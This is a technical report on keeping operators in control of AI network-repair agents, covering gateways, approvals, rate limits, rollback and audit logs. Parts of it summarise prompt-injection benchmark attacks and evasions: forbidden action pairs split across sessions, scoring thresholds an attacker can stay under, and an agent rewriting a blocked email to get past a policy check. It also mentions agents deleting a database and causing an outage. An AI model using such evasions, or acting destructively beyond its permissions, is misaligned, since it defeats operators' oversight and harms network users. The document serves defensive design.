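Finally, a cloud company can host the agent and the data it reasons from, such as the network map, alarm history and notes on past repairs, while the operator keeps the controller. The operator issues the credential, but the agent uses it from the cloud company's machines. The operator writes the controller's rules and usually the agent's instructions, but the cloud company can change the underlying model and platform. The operator can stop the agent by revoking the credential, and the cloud company can also stop it by suspending the service, even during an outage. Deutsche Telekom's MINDR, built on Google's cloud service, probably resembles this arrangement most.

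### A test of control

A vendor can promise "full operator control" in any of these arrangements. An auditor can check the promise by giving one of the operator's engineers five tasks and forbidding any contact with the vendor:

1. Refuse one particular action while allowing the agent's others.
2. Revoke the agent's access to the network.
3. Change a rule, for example by lowering the limit on link B.
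4. List everything the agent attempted last night, including what a check refused.
5. Run the network by hand for a shift.

Using a vendor's web console counts as relying on the vendor's help, because the vendor can withdraw the console and it may fail at the same time as the agent. The auditor should also time how long revocation takes. Some controllers accept a signed token until it expires, so if an engineer revokes an agent's access at 2:15, the agent might still be able to change routes at 3:00. Running the network by hand is the hardest task, since it takes working passwords, an up-to-date map of the network, and engineers who have done it recently.

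| Can the operator, without the vendor's help... | Operator runs agent and controller | Vendor's agent, operator's gateway | Vendor runs both as a service | Cloud company hosts agent and data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse an action? | Yes | Yes | Only through rules on its own routers | Yes, at its controller |
| Revoke access? | Yes | Yes | Only by locking the vendor's controller out | Yes, at its controller |
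| Change a rule? | Yes | Yes, except in the vendor's harness | No, except on the routers | Yes, except in the cloud platform |
| See every attempt? | Yes | Every call that reaches the gateway | Only what reaches the routers | Every call that reaches the controller |
| Return to manual operation? | Yes, with staff in practice | Yes, with staff in practice | Only with its own accounts, tools and staff | Yes, if it keeps a current copy of the data |

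These answers describe the basic form of each arrangement. A managed-service vendor could, for instance, let the operator run a gateway between the agent and the vendor's controller. The operator could then refuse the agent's actions, but not those of the vendor's engineers.

The cloud-hosted agent does better on this test than its reputation might suggest, because the operator keeps the controller. But the test measures power over single actions, and a company that holds the agent's data can influence which actions the agent requests.

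### What the equipment makers say

Nokia, Ericsson and Samsung all told Fierce Network in 2026 that the operator must govern what an agent does. Oguz Sunay of Nokia said the agent can find the best action, but the operator defines the conditions under which it may happen. He wants people to set and approve the policy rather than approve every routine decision. Akhil Gokul of Ericsson separated where a model runs from who governs the network. He said an operator can use someone else's servers and stay in charge if it controls the policies, data access and the agent's permissions, has final authority over changes, and can see everything that happens.

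Arjun Nanjundappa of Samsung agreed that the operator need not own every component, but his list of what it should own is longer than Gokul's. It includes the agent's loop of reasoning, acting and observing, its connections to tools, and its context and memory. Read strictly, this rules out the fault-repair agent even behind a gateway, because its vendor runs the harness and therefore the loop. Gokul's conditions allow that agent, and they seem sufficient for preventing an outage, since a vendor can run the loop without being able to force a command past the operator's checks.

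Nanjundappa's longer list makes more sense as protection against a slower loss of control. Sunay warned of an "intelligence gravity well", in which lock-in moves from hardware to the models, policies and linked network data that drive decisions. The company that controls an agent's context could then influence the network more than the company that hosts the main workload. This context is the information the harness gives the model, including the network's state, the policies and the history of earlier repairs.

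For example, the repair agent chooses link B because its context lists 40 gigabits per second of spare capacity there. If a cloud company's data service calculates that number, a fault in the service changes what the agent requests, even though the operator still holds every credential and wrote every rule. The controller's capacity check would catch the wrong number, but it would not detect that link C, a better choice, was missing from the context. After two years, the notes from thousands of repairs may exist only in the cloud company's format, so a new supplier's agent would have to start without them.

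In *AI agent libraries risk becoming telecom's new OSS trap*, Daws (2026) also places the lock-in in the libraries of ready-made agents and the "bus" that connects them, rather than in the model. Powell worries more about the models. The two concerns call for different precautions. A second model under contract helps if a supplier withdraws the first, but it does little for an operator that cannot export its context.

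All three equipment makers have a commercial interest in this debate. *Ericsson makes AI agents core to its OSS/BSS stack* (de Looper, 2026) describes Ericsson's new blueprint for operators' management and billing software, in which agents orchestrate network changes. TelecomTV reports that Ericsson also leads a working group with the Australian operator Telstra on a shared "knowledge plane" for autonomous networks, so it can influence how operators will organise the context. When equipment makers warn about cloud companies that hold the context, they are warning about competitors. Their calls for open standards deserve somewhat more weight, because open interfaces would also make their own products easier to replace. But it is easy for a vendor to say that the operator must govern, so an operator should ask each of the three to let the operator's engineers try the five tasks on the actual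 product.

### The case for a vendor-run execution point

The company that built a router knows best what a command does to it, including any undocumented effects. It has probably seen the same fault at other customers. If it also runs the controller, one team can diagnose and repair a failure at night without first having to persuade another company's staff.

Many operators also lack the staff to do this themselves. Powell told Fierce Network that very few AI researchers work in telecom businesses outside the United States and China. Soldani, Nahi and colleagues (2026), in *6G*, argue for operator control, but they recommend owning a component only where the benefits exceed the costs of maintaining, securing and integrating it. A small operator might be safer with a competent vendor if its night shift doesn't understand the gateway.

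However, the vendor can use most of this expertise without holding the credential. Its agent can diagnose the fault and request the repair through the operator's gateway with little delay. The vendor also knows the equipment better than the operator's network, and may not know which link carries emergency calls or where engineers are working that night.

An outage at the Australian telecoms operator Optus in September 2025 shows how a vendor-run change can go wrong, though no AI was involved. According to Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), which summarises the independent review, Nokia's engineers were upgrading eighteen firewalls at Optus's request. The first fifteen upgrades went well. Before the sixteenth, an engineer isolated the firewall as a precaution, but the chosen procedure didn't include diverting its traffic. Ordinary calls switched to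 another path automatically, but emergency calls did not.

Nokia and Optus both received alerts during the upgrade. Nokia's engineers assumed theirs was a side effect of the work. Optus's engineers asked Nokia's command centre whether the alert was related to the upgrade, and nobody investigated further. The companies took 13 hours to understand the problem, according to AAP's *Optus sued by watchdog over triple zero network outage*, and 455 of about 600 emergency calls failed. The outage has been linked to two deaths.

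ChannelNews' *Optus Outsourcing Blamed For Loss of Control In Deadly Triple Zero Outage* interprets the review as finding that Optus lost effective control of its network operations by outsourcing them. That is plausible, but the review also blames Optus directly. RNZ (2025) reports that Optus gave Nokia incorrect instructions. Optus also monitored emergency calls only as a national total, which would have hidden a regional failure from its own engineers too. Surfing Complexity criticises the review for listing ten mistakes without examining why each decision made sense at the time, so the review is weak evidence on whether outsourcing was to blame.

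In the exchange about the alert, Optus relied on the vendor to tell it whether the vendor's own work was causing trouble. An operator that hands over the execution point should therefore keep its own accounts on the routers and its own regional alarms for essential services. The operator will still face the consequences, as Optus does now that the Australian regulator, ACMA (2026), has taken it to court.

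Contract terms don't replace these powers. Soldani and colleagues suggest four protections for operators that must rely on a vendor's AI platform: access to training data and model documentation, open interfaces to the model, the right to move models elsewhere without the vendor's approval, and live access to the data that the vendor's network functions produce. All four help an operator inspect the service or leave it, but none would have let the operator refuse the route change that night.

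### An operator-internal layer for agent tools

Soldani and colleagues of the Japanese operator Rakuten Mobile propose that the operator run everything between the agent and the network. Their Network MCP Platform uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP) inside the operator's own systems. Its central component is a program called an MCP router, which forwards tool calls and is unrelated to the routers that carry traffic.

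When the repair agent requests a route change, the MCP router first checks that the call has the right form, that the agent is allowed to make it, and that the agent has not exceeded its quota. High-risk actions also go through a trial on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the network. An adapter then translates the call into a request on the standard management interface, such as NETCONF, which applies its own authentication and authorization as it would for any other caller. Afterwards, the MCP router records the result and a check of the network's condition.

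Soldani and colleagues call the standard interface the "authoritative" execution path. The new layer can refuse an action that the controller would have accepted, but it cannot permit one that the controller refuses. This makes the proposal fairly safe to adopt in stages. If the MCP router contains a mistake, the older checks still apply, provided the operator gives the adapters accounts with narrow permissions. The operator can also replace the agent vendor without rebuilding its connections to the network.

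So far, the evidence comes from two workflows on Rakuten Mobile's live network. In one, agents gathered information about a fault in the radio network, chose a recovery action, carried it out through MCP tools and verified the result. In the other, an agent investigated the availability of the voice-call system without changing anything. Where it could not reach part of the system, its report left the matter open. Soldani and colleagues report no counts, success rates or delays for either workflow, and nobody has tested the controls against an attacker. They also say that earlier claims about the platform, including that it could contain a misbehaving agent in under a second, lack support.

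TM Forum separately scored Rakuten Mobile's automated energy-saving system 4.0 for autonomy. The system forecasts traffic, switches parts of the radio network off and on, and reverses its changes if service suffers. After repeated failures, it stops acting on the affected equipment and opens a ticket. But TM Forum validates the method and documents behind such a score, not the network's performance, and the assessment did not cover the MCP platform. The two workflows show that an operator can connect agents to live tools through its own layer, but not how often that layer would stop a bad route change.

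### Depending on several vendors at once

Wu warns that an agent's model, hosting, framework, tools and connections can each come from a different supplier, so even an operator that passes all five tasks may depend on companies it has never dealt with. If the cloud company behind the fault-repair agent replaces the model with a newer version, the agent may begin to prefer rerouting over restarting, although the operator's rules and the tools have not changed. Even the agent vendor may not notice the difference.

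Such a chain of suppliers also makes the agent less reliable than any one of them. Suppose that each of the five parts works 99.9% of the time, that they fail independently, and that the agent needs all five:

$$0.999^5 \approx 0.995 \quad\Rightarrow\quad (1 - 0.995) \times 8760 \text{ hours} \approx 44 \text{ hours a year}$$

One such supplier alone would be unavailable for about 9 hours a year. If two of the parts run in the same data centre, their failures will overlap and the total will be lower, but one fault there stops both. Either way, the network has to keep working without the agent for many hours a year, and some of those hours may fall during an outage.

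Large operators cannot fully inspect the chain either. Jeremy Legg of AT&T, quoted by TelecomTV, lists the cybersecurity risks from outside software suppliers and AI agents among the industry problems AT&T cannot solve alone. The Norwegian operator Telenor asks its suppliers whether they use the newest AI models to search for weaknesses in their products, and wants to hear about a weakness before the fix is ready. An operator could ask an agent vendor for similar notice of changes to the model behind an agent. The vendor can only pass on what its own suppliers disclose, so the operator should also rerun a fixed set of test faults every week and check whether the agent's requests have changed.

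### What switching off an agent leaves behind

Most ways to stop an agent today come from ordinary computer administration. Wu lists ending the agent's process, revoking its key, suspending its account and blocking its network connection. These work quickly, but without regard to what the agent is in the middle of doing.

Suppose the agent plans a repair in three calls, which will move traffic off link A, restart a faulty unit at the end of that link, and move the traffic back. An engineer becomes suspicious and ends the process after the second call. The controller has carried out both calls correctly, and link A now carries no traffic. The plan to use it again existed only in the harness's memory. The controller still has a record of the two commands, so Wu's claim that ending an agent's process leaves no trace is too strong here, but the record doesn't show that a third command was due.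 If link B fails a week later, the north may lose service even though link A works.

Stopping the agent during a call causes a different problem. The controller may have changed five of the twelve routers when the engineer revokes the credential. The controller will probably finish the job, since it has already accepted the request. If the engineer also stops that job, five routers will send the north's traffic towards link B while seven still send it towards link A, and some of the traffic may loop between routers and never arrive.

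A safer order is to refuse new calls at the gateway, let the controller finish or reverse the change in progress, save the agent's state, and then end the process. An operator that runs the gateway and the controller can do most of this alone, but saving the state requires access to the harness, which the vendor may run. Some agent frameworks, such as LangGraph, can suspend a run, wait for a person's answer and continue. But Wu points out that developers build such pauses into the agent's own code, and that no standard interface lets an outside authority trigger one and get a guaranteed response.

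Wu also says that most current methods can only let the agent run or stop it. An operator with its own gateway can already do more, such as refusing route changes while still letting the agent read alarms. The main thing still missing is a way to save and resume the agent's work. Wu's draft proposes work on a standard for this, but it is an individual submission without the IETF's formal backing. Wu works for Huawei and wrote it with staff from Cisco, China Mobile and Telefónica, so both sellers and buyers of network equipment contributed.

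Switching the agent back on also needs care. Soldani and colleagues want the operator to compare unfinished operations with the network's actual state before any agent repeats a command. Otherwise, an agent that never received the reply to its restart request may repeat the request and disconnect the same phones again. They also note that disabling an agent cannot restore a network whose state is spread over many devices. An engineer has to restore it, using the operator's own accounts and a copy of the settings from before the change.

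## Setting the rules, approvals and rollback for a change

An engineer can restore the old settings only if they were saved before the agent's change, so the operator has to set the procedure for a change in advance. *Governance Framework for AI-Mediated Autonomous Network Device Management* (Smith and Pai, 2026) proposes detailed rules for this. Smith and Pai work for Arrcus, which makes routing software, and their paper is an individual Internet-Draft that the IETF has not endorsed. The draft assumes an agent that works directly on one router, but the fault-repair agent works through a controller, so some of the rules need adapting.

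### One change, step by step

For the route change in the invented case, the procedure could run as follows:

1. **Propose.** The agent sends "change route, north, link B" with the incident number. Nothing changes on the network yet.
2. **Validate.** The gateway and the controller check the request against the operator's rules and the current state of the network.
3. **Approve.** An engineer authorises this exact change. For minor actions, a standing permission is enough.
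4. **Save.** The controller stores the current settings of the dozen routers involved.
5. **Commit.** The controller applies the change provisionally.
6. **Monitor.** A program other than the agent measures the north's traffic, the load on link B and the connections to the routers.
7. **Keep or undo.** If the measurements are good, that program confirms the change. Otherwise the old settings return and an engineer takes over.

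Smith and Pai say an agent must not make a change unless it can save the old state first. After the change, it must take fresh readings and ignore any timer that suppresses repeated alarms. Suppose the agent raises an alarm at 2:10 and mutes duplicates for five minutes, the draft's default. If its repair fails and it checks at 2:13 by looking for new alarms, it will find none and wrongly report success.

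They also want the agent to undo a change that merely fails to help. This seems right, because an ineffective change left in place makes the next diagnosis harder. But in their design, the agent's own software saves the state, checks the result and performs the rollback. If the vendor runs that software, the vendor is judging its own repair, so the operator should give these jobs to the controller and a separate monitoring program.

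### Proposing and committing as separate powers

Language models are good at gathering evidence and drafting a change, but that gives little assurance that the change is safe to make. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era*, a survey led by Nokia Bell Labs, therefore separate what a system can infer from what it can verify and what it may execute. They want the model to generate proposals while controllers, verifiers and change-management systems govern execution.

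The practical reason for separating the checks from the model is that a model tends to repeat its own mistakes. If it has misread the spare capacity on link B, it will probably use the same wrong number when asked whether the route change is safe. The controller's own capacity check would catch the error. Separation also lets the vendor replace the model without giving the new one any power over the network.

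Production incidents with coding agents include a 2025 database deletion involving the company Replit and a reported outage at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, involving its tool Kiro. If an agent can only propose a deletion, another component or a person must approve it before it happens.

### Rules to write before the agent starts

#### Permitted actions and targets

Smith and Pai use two lists to define what an agent may do. The developer's registry contains every action the software can perform, and the operator's allow list contains those the operator has approved for its own network. The agent may take only actions that are on both lists and not on a separate block list. If the model suggests an action that isn't in the registry, the agent discards it. Smith and Pai also ban arbitrary command-line commands, since a tool that runs any text the model writes would make the lists pointless.

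Each entry also needs limits on its arguments. For the fault-repair agent, the operator might permit restarts of session managers 1 to 8 and route changes among links A, B and C. In OSPF, a routing protocol that sends traffic along the path with the lowest total cost, the draft allows the agent to set a link's cost from 1 to 65534. It leaves 65535 to a person because that value has a special meaning in the protocol.

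#### Rate limits

| Limit | Default | Highest the draft recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs per hour, all targets together | 5 | 20 |
| Repairs to one target in 24 hours | 3 | 5 |
| Irreversible actions on one target in 24 hours | 1 | 2 |
| Retries for one fault before calling a person | 3 | 5 |
| Queries to the model per hour | 20 | 60 |

Smith and Pai give no data behind these numbers, so an operator should treat them as a starting point. Their rule that the agent must count from its stored records, not from memory, is more useful because it stops an agent that crashes and restarts from getting a fresh allowance.

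The limits are also designed for one agent per device. With a separate agent on each of 1,000 routers, the default of five repairs an hour would allow 5,000 repairs an hour across the network. An operator therefore needs another limit in the controller on total repairs by all agents.

#### The management connection

If the agent cuts the connection that engineers use to reach a router, someone may have to drive to the site. Smith and Pai therefore forbid any action that could affect this access. The agent may not touch management interfaces or change routing policies, access lists, login rules, or time and name services. A wrong clock, for example, can make a router reject valid credentials as expired.

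The draft identifies protected interfaces partly by name, such as any that contain "mgmt" or begin with "lo". The second pattern is meant for loopbacks, the internal addresses by which engineers often reach a router, but it would also protect a customer link called "London-2". That mistake is harmless, but it would be worse to leave a link that carries management traffic unprotected because it has an ordinary name like "uplink-7" and nobody has put it on the list. Many networks carry management and customer traffic over the same links, so a name check isn't enough. The controller should calculate whether it could still reach every router after the change.

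#### No changes while routing is settling

When a link fails, routers exchange updates and compute new paths, a process called convergence. Until it finishes, traffic readings will soon be out of date, and a change by the agent can trigger convergence again. Smith and Pai stop all repairs when two or more critical alarms linked to convergence, such as lost sessions between neighbouring routers, appear in the same round of measurements. The agent then only monitors the network and calls an engineer.

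A cut cable raises these same alarms, so the rule would keep the agent idle at the start of some of the worst outages. The rule is still worth keeping, because the routers are already moving traffic away from the broken cable. The rule also spaces out the agent's own route changes, since each one makes the routers compute new paths.

#### Repairs with several steps

The draft goes further and bans any repair in which later steps depend on earlier ones. Its example is moving traffic off an interface, modifying the interface and moving the traffic back. This is almost the same plan as the one that left link A without traffic when an engineer stopped the agent halfway. Another rule allows only one target per action, which would also rule out the north's route change because it affects a dozen routers.

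Taken literally, these rules limit the agent to small repairs on single devices. That is a reasonable place to start, because agents with write access have had little public testing. An operator that wants the agent to do more can have it submit the whole plan, including the step that returns the traffic, for an engineer to approve as one change. The draft's starting configuration is even more cautious, with repairs off and a dry-run mode on, and the operator has to change both settings before the agent can act.

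### Sorting actions into tiers

Smith and Pai give every action a risk level. Clearing a counter is low risk, resetting a session between two routers is medium risk, and changing a routing cost is high risk. By default, the agent may take low-risk and medium-risk actions alone. For high-risk actions, it opens a ticket and waits for a person.

The draft records separately whether an action is reversible. An agent may take an irreversible action within its risk limit only if the fault is critical. This prevents irreversible fixes for trivial faults, but permits them when time is short and the diagnosis is most likely to be rushed. The draft also describes clearing a counter as non-destructive. Clearing it doesn't affect traffic, but it erases the old count, which an engineer might have needed to find the fault.

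A simpler scheme for the fault-repair agent would combine impact and reversibility:

| Tier | Example | What an undo leaves behind | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Fetch alarms and traffic counters | Nothing to undo | Standing permission |
| Brief disruption | Restart one session manager | Dropped connections stay dropped, but phones reconnect | Limited batch |
| Regional change | Move the north's traffic to link B | The old route returns, but not the calls that failed meanwhile | An engineer, for each change |
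| Destructive | Delete stored settings or logs | Possibly a permanent loss | The agent has no permission |

Restoring a setting doesn't reverse the effects of changing it. Restoring a route after two minutes doesn't undo an emergency call that failed in the meantime. An operator also can't recall a customer's data once the agent has sent it outside, and can undo a deletion only if there is a backup that the agent couldn't also delete. Replacing a router's software may be reversible in principle, but if the old version no longer starts, someone has to go to the site.

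Some designs calculate the need for approval instead of using a table. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, scores each action *a* on irreversibility (ρ), reach (*Bl*) and sensitivity of the data (*Se*), each from 0 to 1, and requires approval if the weighted sum exceeds a threshold:

$$I(a) = w_\rho\,\rho(a) + w_\beta\,Bl(a) + w_\sigma\,Se(a) > \theta$$

If a weighted sum decides which changes need approval, an irreversible change can fall below the threshold because its reach is small. Suppose, for illustration, that the weights are 0.4 for irreversibility, 0.4 for reach and 0.2 for sensitivity, and the threshold is 0.45. Deleting one router's only stored configuration might score 1 for irreversibility, 0.1 for reach and 0 for sensitivity. The total is 0.44, so the deletion needs no approval. The operator can choose better weights, but it is safer to make irreversibility a separate trigger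 for approval.

### Approval for one exact change

Suppose the vendor's harness shows the engineer on call a window with the text "Reroute northern traffic to restore service?" and a button. The engineer clicks the button, and the harness records an approval. The controller cannot verify that anyone clicked or what the window contained. If a fault or an attacker caused the harness to send a different route, the approval would appear to cover that route too.

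Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, who work for companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta, wrote *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (2026). An IETF working group has since adopted the text and continues it as draft-ietf-wimse-aims. In their July 2026 version, a confirmation in the agent's interface doesn't count as authorization by itself. It must lead to an authorization server issuing a grant, which is a permission that states who may do what, to which target and until when.

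The authorization server could send a notification to the engineer's phone, outside the agent's software, and issue the grant once the engineer approves there. The message should show the arguments themselves, "north, link A to link B", because a summary written by the model may leave out the detail that matters. Kasselman and colleagues suggest the CIBA protocol for these approvals, but acknowledge that it doesn't fit well when an agent needs approval partway through a task, and that this case may need more standards work.

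An ordinary access token may still be too broad, since the agent can use it for many requests. In Muruaga's narrower design, the approval service computes a fingerprint of the action, the target and the arguments, and puts it in a token that works once, in one session, for a limited time. Before the action runs, the enforcement point computes the fingerprint again from the actual request. If the engineer approved link B and the request is for link C, the fingerprints differ and the request fails. In Muruaga's own tests, the system rejected tokens with changed arguments, expired tokens and used ones.

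Kasselman and colleagues describe a related safeguard, the transaction token, which becomes invalid if anyone changes the transaction's details. They intend it for the programs behind a tool, where an ordinary token might leak through a log file and let a thief start a different transaction.

Even an approval bound to its arguments can become outdated if conditions change before the agent uses it. The engineer may approve the move to link B at 2:12, when the link has room, but the agent may not use the approval until 2:40, by which time the link may be full. A short expiry helps, and the controller should repeat its capacity check just before it commits the change.

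### Approving each action or a batch

At the draft's highest rate of 20 repairs an hour, one reviewer would have three minutes for each and no time for other work. At the default of five, the reviewer has twelve minutes for each but still has to stay alert. Suppose one proposal in 200 is harmful. An eight-hour shift at the default rate brings at most 40 proposals, so the reviewer sees a harmful one about once in five shifts. After weeks of sensible proposals, the reviewer starts approving them out of habit, and the approval step then delays every repair but catches few harmful ones.

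The alternative is to approve a limited batch in advance. For example, an engineer could permit up to three restarts among session managers 1 to 8 before 6:00, one at a time. The permission would end if a restart didn't clear its alarm. The engineer reads this once, while awake, and can work out that at worst three groups of phones will lose their connection for a few seconds. Nobody reviews the second and third restarts before they happen, so the automatic checks must still run on each.

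Batch approval suits restarts much better than route changes, because route changes that are acceptable individually can together fill link B. A batch of route changes would need a limit on the total traffic moved, and to set that limit the engineer would have to predict the night's traffic. It's better to approve route changes one at a time and, if the agent requests too many for that, to ask why the network needs so much rerouting.

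### Harmful sequences of permitted actions

The same problem arises without a batch. An agent may have permission to move traffic off link A and to restart the router at the end of link B. Either action alone is safe on a normal night, but if the agent does both, the north loses service. A check that evaluates each request separately will approve both.

Muruaga's check also considers earlier actions in the session. The operator lists pairs of action types that must not occur in the same session, and the gateway refuses any action that would complete a pair. The operator can ban longer ordered sequences in the same way. The classic use is to prevent data theft by letting an agent read confidential files or send email, but not both in the same session.

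If one agent hands work to another, the second gets only the permissions that both its own role and the first agent allow, and it inherits all the first agent's prohibitions. Otherwise, an agent forbidden to combine two actions could do the first and delegate the second.

#### What the attacks showed

Muruaga tested this with AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking, travel and messaging tasks while exposed to planted text meant to divert them. After the agent's first legitimate tool call, a test program inserted the attacker's call, as if the attacker fully controlled the model, so the experiment didn't depend on whether the model fell for the text. Muruaga ran 609 combinations of task and attack, each with and without the defence.

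| Attack | Succeeded without the defence | Succeeded with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out | 75% to 100%, depending on the domain | 0% |
| Destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulating records or bookings | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Eighteen attacks still succeeded. Fourteen of them used the same type of action as the user's task. For instance, an agent asked to create one calendar event could also create the attacker's. The other four deleted files, because nobody had listed "read, then delete" as a forbidden pair.

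Muruaga doesn't regard either cause as a core limitation. For a network agent, the first looks quite serious, because a harmful route change is the same type of action as a helpful one. The rules would also treat the two nights described above the same way. A ban on "move traffic" followed by "restart router" would prevent the outage, but it would also block the legitimate repair, which moves traffic off link A and restarts the router at its end. The operator would need rules that specify the link.

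The gap is clearer on a second benchmark, InjecAgent. The defence blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, which take at least two steps, but it let through 60.4% (about 308) of the 510 attacks that do harm with one permitted action. The bad route change at 2:12 also did harm with one permitted action. The protection against theft depends on a complete list, since removing a single pair from the list let 39.9% of the thefts succeed.

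The agent completed fewer of the users' tasks with the defence in place. In a separate test with 949 combinations, the completion rate fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused everything that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person gave the approval. Simulated approval therefore recovered about five points, but the simulation did not include fatigue. All the tests are synthetic, and Muruaga designed the attacks to target the system's own weak points.

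One of those attacks got through by splitting the forbidden pair across two sessions, because each session starts with an empty history. A vendor's harness may well open a new session for every alarm, so for a network it would make more sense to keep the history by region or link for at least a day.

#### Checks that count repetitions

Some harmful sequences consist of one action repeated. *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) gives each request a risk score, which the agent's recent behaviour can raise. In one test, an agent made 500 individually valid requests for financial transfers. A checker with the same scoring but no memory of earlier requests approved all 500. The protocol approved two without human review, began escalating after three and began refusing after eleven.

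This is strong evidence that a check needs memory, but weaker evidence for this particular protocol, because Smith and Pai's simple limit of three repairs per target a day would also have stopped a long run of repeated restarts. In an earlier version of the protocol, many harmless requests in one area also raised the agent's score in an unrelated one, so the protocol refused requests it should have allowed. Fernandez fixed this by counting separately for each agent, type of action and resource.

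Counting each agent's actions separately leaves another gap, because ten agents with two free actions each can take twenty on the same resource. Fernandez also shows that an attacker who knows the scoring formula can keep every request within the rules. So an operator should also limit the total effect, such as the traffic moved onto link B in an hour, whichever agents moved it.

### Undoing a change with confirmed commit

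NETCONF's confirmed commit, defined in RFC 6241, suits the provisional commit in step 5. The controller marks the change as provisional, and the router applies it and starts a timer (600 seconds by default). The router restores the old settings by itself unless a second, confirming commit arrives before the timer runs out.

Suppose the route change at 2:12 also diverts the router's management traffic onto a path where a filter drops it. The controller loses contact, so it can send neither a command to undo the change nor the confirmation that would make it permanent. Without that confirmation, the router restores its previous configuration by 2:22 with the default timer, or by 2:14 with a limit of 120 seconds.

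The shorter limit shortens the loss of contact by eight minutes, and the outage by the same amount if customers' traffic is affected too. But the checks have to finish within it. If routing needs 30 seconds to settle, fresh traffic counters take 60 and the decision takes 10, the confirmation can go out after 100 seconds. If the counters update only every five minutes, the same steps take 340 seconds. A 120-second limit would then undo every good change, moving the traffic twice without any benefit.

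The operator should therefore time its checks before it chooses the limit.

#### Who sends the confirmation

If the harness confirms automatically as soon as the router replies, the timer protects only against a lost connection. An overloaded link B doesn't cut the management connection, so this change would not be rolled back. The monitoring program should send the confirmation instead, after checking the load.

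Each of the dozen routers runs its own timer. If the controller confirms nine of them and then loses contact with the other three, those three go back to link A while the nine stay on link B. The controller should wait until all twelve have passed their checks before it confirms any. This makes a split much less likely but doesn't rule it out. Confirmed commit reverts only settings, so it can't undo the restart at 2:10.

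### When a check fails

Blocking is the better default when the gateway is unreachable. Customers' traffic doesn't pass through the gateway, so blocking commands doesn't cut anyone off directly. Smith and Pai want the same default for every failed check. If the agent can't look up its rate limit, it must assume it has reached the limit, and if it can't tell whether an interface is protected, it must treat it as protected. It also must not make repairs when it can't reach the model, write to its log or notify a person.

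They justify this by saying that a missed repair generally costs less than a wrong one. That depends on the numbers. Suppose a wrong route change causes 180 minutes of outage, and a blocked repair means that customers wait 20 minutes for an engineer. If the agent is wrong with probability *q*, blocking is better when

$$180\,q > 20 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q > \tfrac{1}{9} \approx 11\%$$

An agent that is wrong less than one time in nine would therefore do better unchecked, at least against ordinary mistakes. But its usual error rate doesn't predict what it will do if an attacker has taken the gateway down and planted a false trouble ticket, so blocking route changes is still safer. The choice is less clear for restarts, and an operator could let the controller accept a few of them based on its own checks while the gateway is down.

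Undoing a change must not depend on the component that has failed. If the gateway stops working between a provisional commit and its confirmation, the routers' timers still restore the old settings.

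## Choosing who writes the audit record

By nine in the morning, the routers are back on link A and the north has service again, but the operator and the agent vendor disagree about what happened at 2:12. According to the vendor's agent log, the model read 40 gigabits per second of spare capacity on link B, while the operator's controller recorded 10 for the same minute. The harness may have used an old counter reading or corrupted a new one, or someone may have edited a record after the outage. An auditor who arrives a week later is unlikely to be able to tell which happened unless different parties wrote the two records and neither could edit the other's.

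### What each party can write down

Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) propose in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* that the user, the agent and the service it calls each record their own behaviour, so that an auditor need not rely on one central observer. The document is an individual Internet-Draft from engineers at Ericsson and the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT. They also keep the store for these records separate from the agent. They argue that an agent's records of itself are useful, but can't on their own give outsiders proof that the agent's owner would be unable to deny later.

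In the invented case, five parties could record something about the route change.

| Writer | What it can record | What it misses | Its interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness (vendor) | The prompt, the model's reasoning, each tool call and the reply | Anything it drops; what the command did to traffic | Making the agent look competent; avoiding compensation |
| Gateway (operator) | Every call that reaches it, with arguments and incident number, including refused calls | Calls the harness never sent; commands sent another way | Making the operator's rules look adequate |
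| Authorization server (operator) | Who approved which change, and until when | Whether the agent used the approval | Making approvals look careful |
| Controller or router (operator) | The command, the account, the time and the new settings | The reason; which agent acted, if several share an account | Making the network look well run |
| Outside party | What others send it, or its own dealings with the agent | Everything else | Varies; a model company's own product may be at fault |

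Suppose the agent asks for link C, the gateway refuses, and the agent then asks for link B. The controller receives only the second request, so in its record the reroute looks like the agent's first choice. Nian and colleagues describe the same problem with an email. A policy check blocks an agent's message, and the agent rewrites it and gets a person's approval. If the record contains only the message that was sent, an auditor can't tell ordinary work from a successful attempt to get around the policy. Nian and colleagues say current traces of agent runs rarely mark retries and approvals as separate steps.

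The authorization server usually stops recording once it issues a grant. Its record can prove that an engineer approved the move to link B at 2:12, but the entry looks the same whether the agent used the approval immediately, at 2:40 or never.

The interests in the last column probably rarely lead to forgery. More often they affect what a company chooses to record. A vendor designs its agent log mainly to help its own programmers find faults, and they may see no use in recording a reply that the harness discarded.

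### Records that networks already keep

An operator doesn't have to build its side of the record from nothing, because most networks already keep several kinds.

TACACS+ can also record the commands typed on a router, which is called accounting. The router sends the central server the user account, the address the session came from, the command and the time. Since the record is stored on another machine, someone who takes over the router can't erase it from the router. But the record contains the command and not its effect, and requests that arrive through NETCONF often don't appear in it. Some operators also turn on accounting for logins but forget to turn it on for commands.

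System logs, or syslog, are short messages that devices send about events such as a failed link or a restarted process. They are good evidence of effects. For example, a message that the session manager started up at 2:10 comes from the software that restarted, not from the program that ordered the restart. However, many devices send these messages without waiting for an acknowledgement, so when links overload during an outage, some messages can be lost without leaving a visible gap.

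A configuration history is a series of dated copies of a device's settings. Comparing two copies gives the old and new value of every changed field, which the other records often lack. However, the comparison misses any change that is made and reversed between copies. If the controller saves a copy at each commit, the history contains the move to link B. A backup program that runs once a night at 1:00 would miss the move if the routers return to link A at 2:22, because the copies made before and after it would be identical.

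Routers that support RFC 6470, an internet standard from 2012, can also notify other programs whenever their settings change. The notification includes the account, the session, the requester's address, the location of the change in the settings and the kind of edit. It omits the new value, so it would show that the next hop of the northern routes changed, but not that the routes now point to link B. A separate notification for confirmed commit distinguishes a change that someone confirmed from one that someone cancelled or that timed out. A timeout notification at 2:22 would establish that the router restored the old settings by itself. A monitoring program has to subscribe beforehand, and if its connection drops during the fault, it misses some notifications unless the router can replay them.

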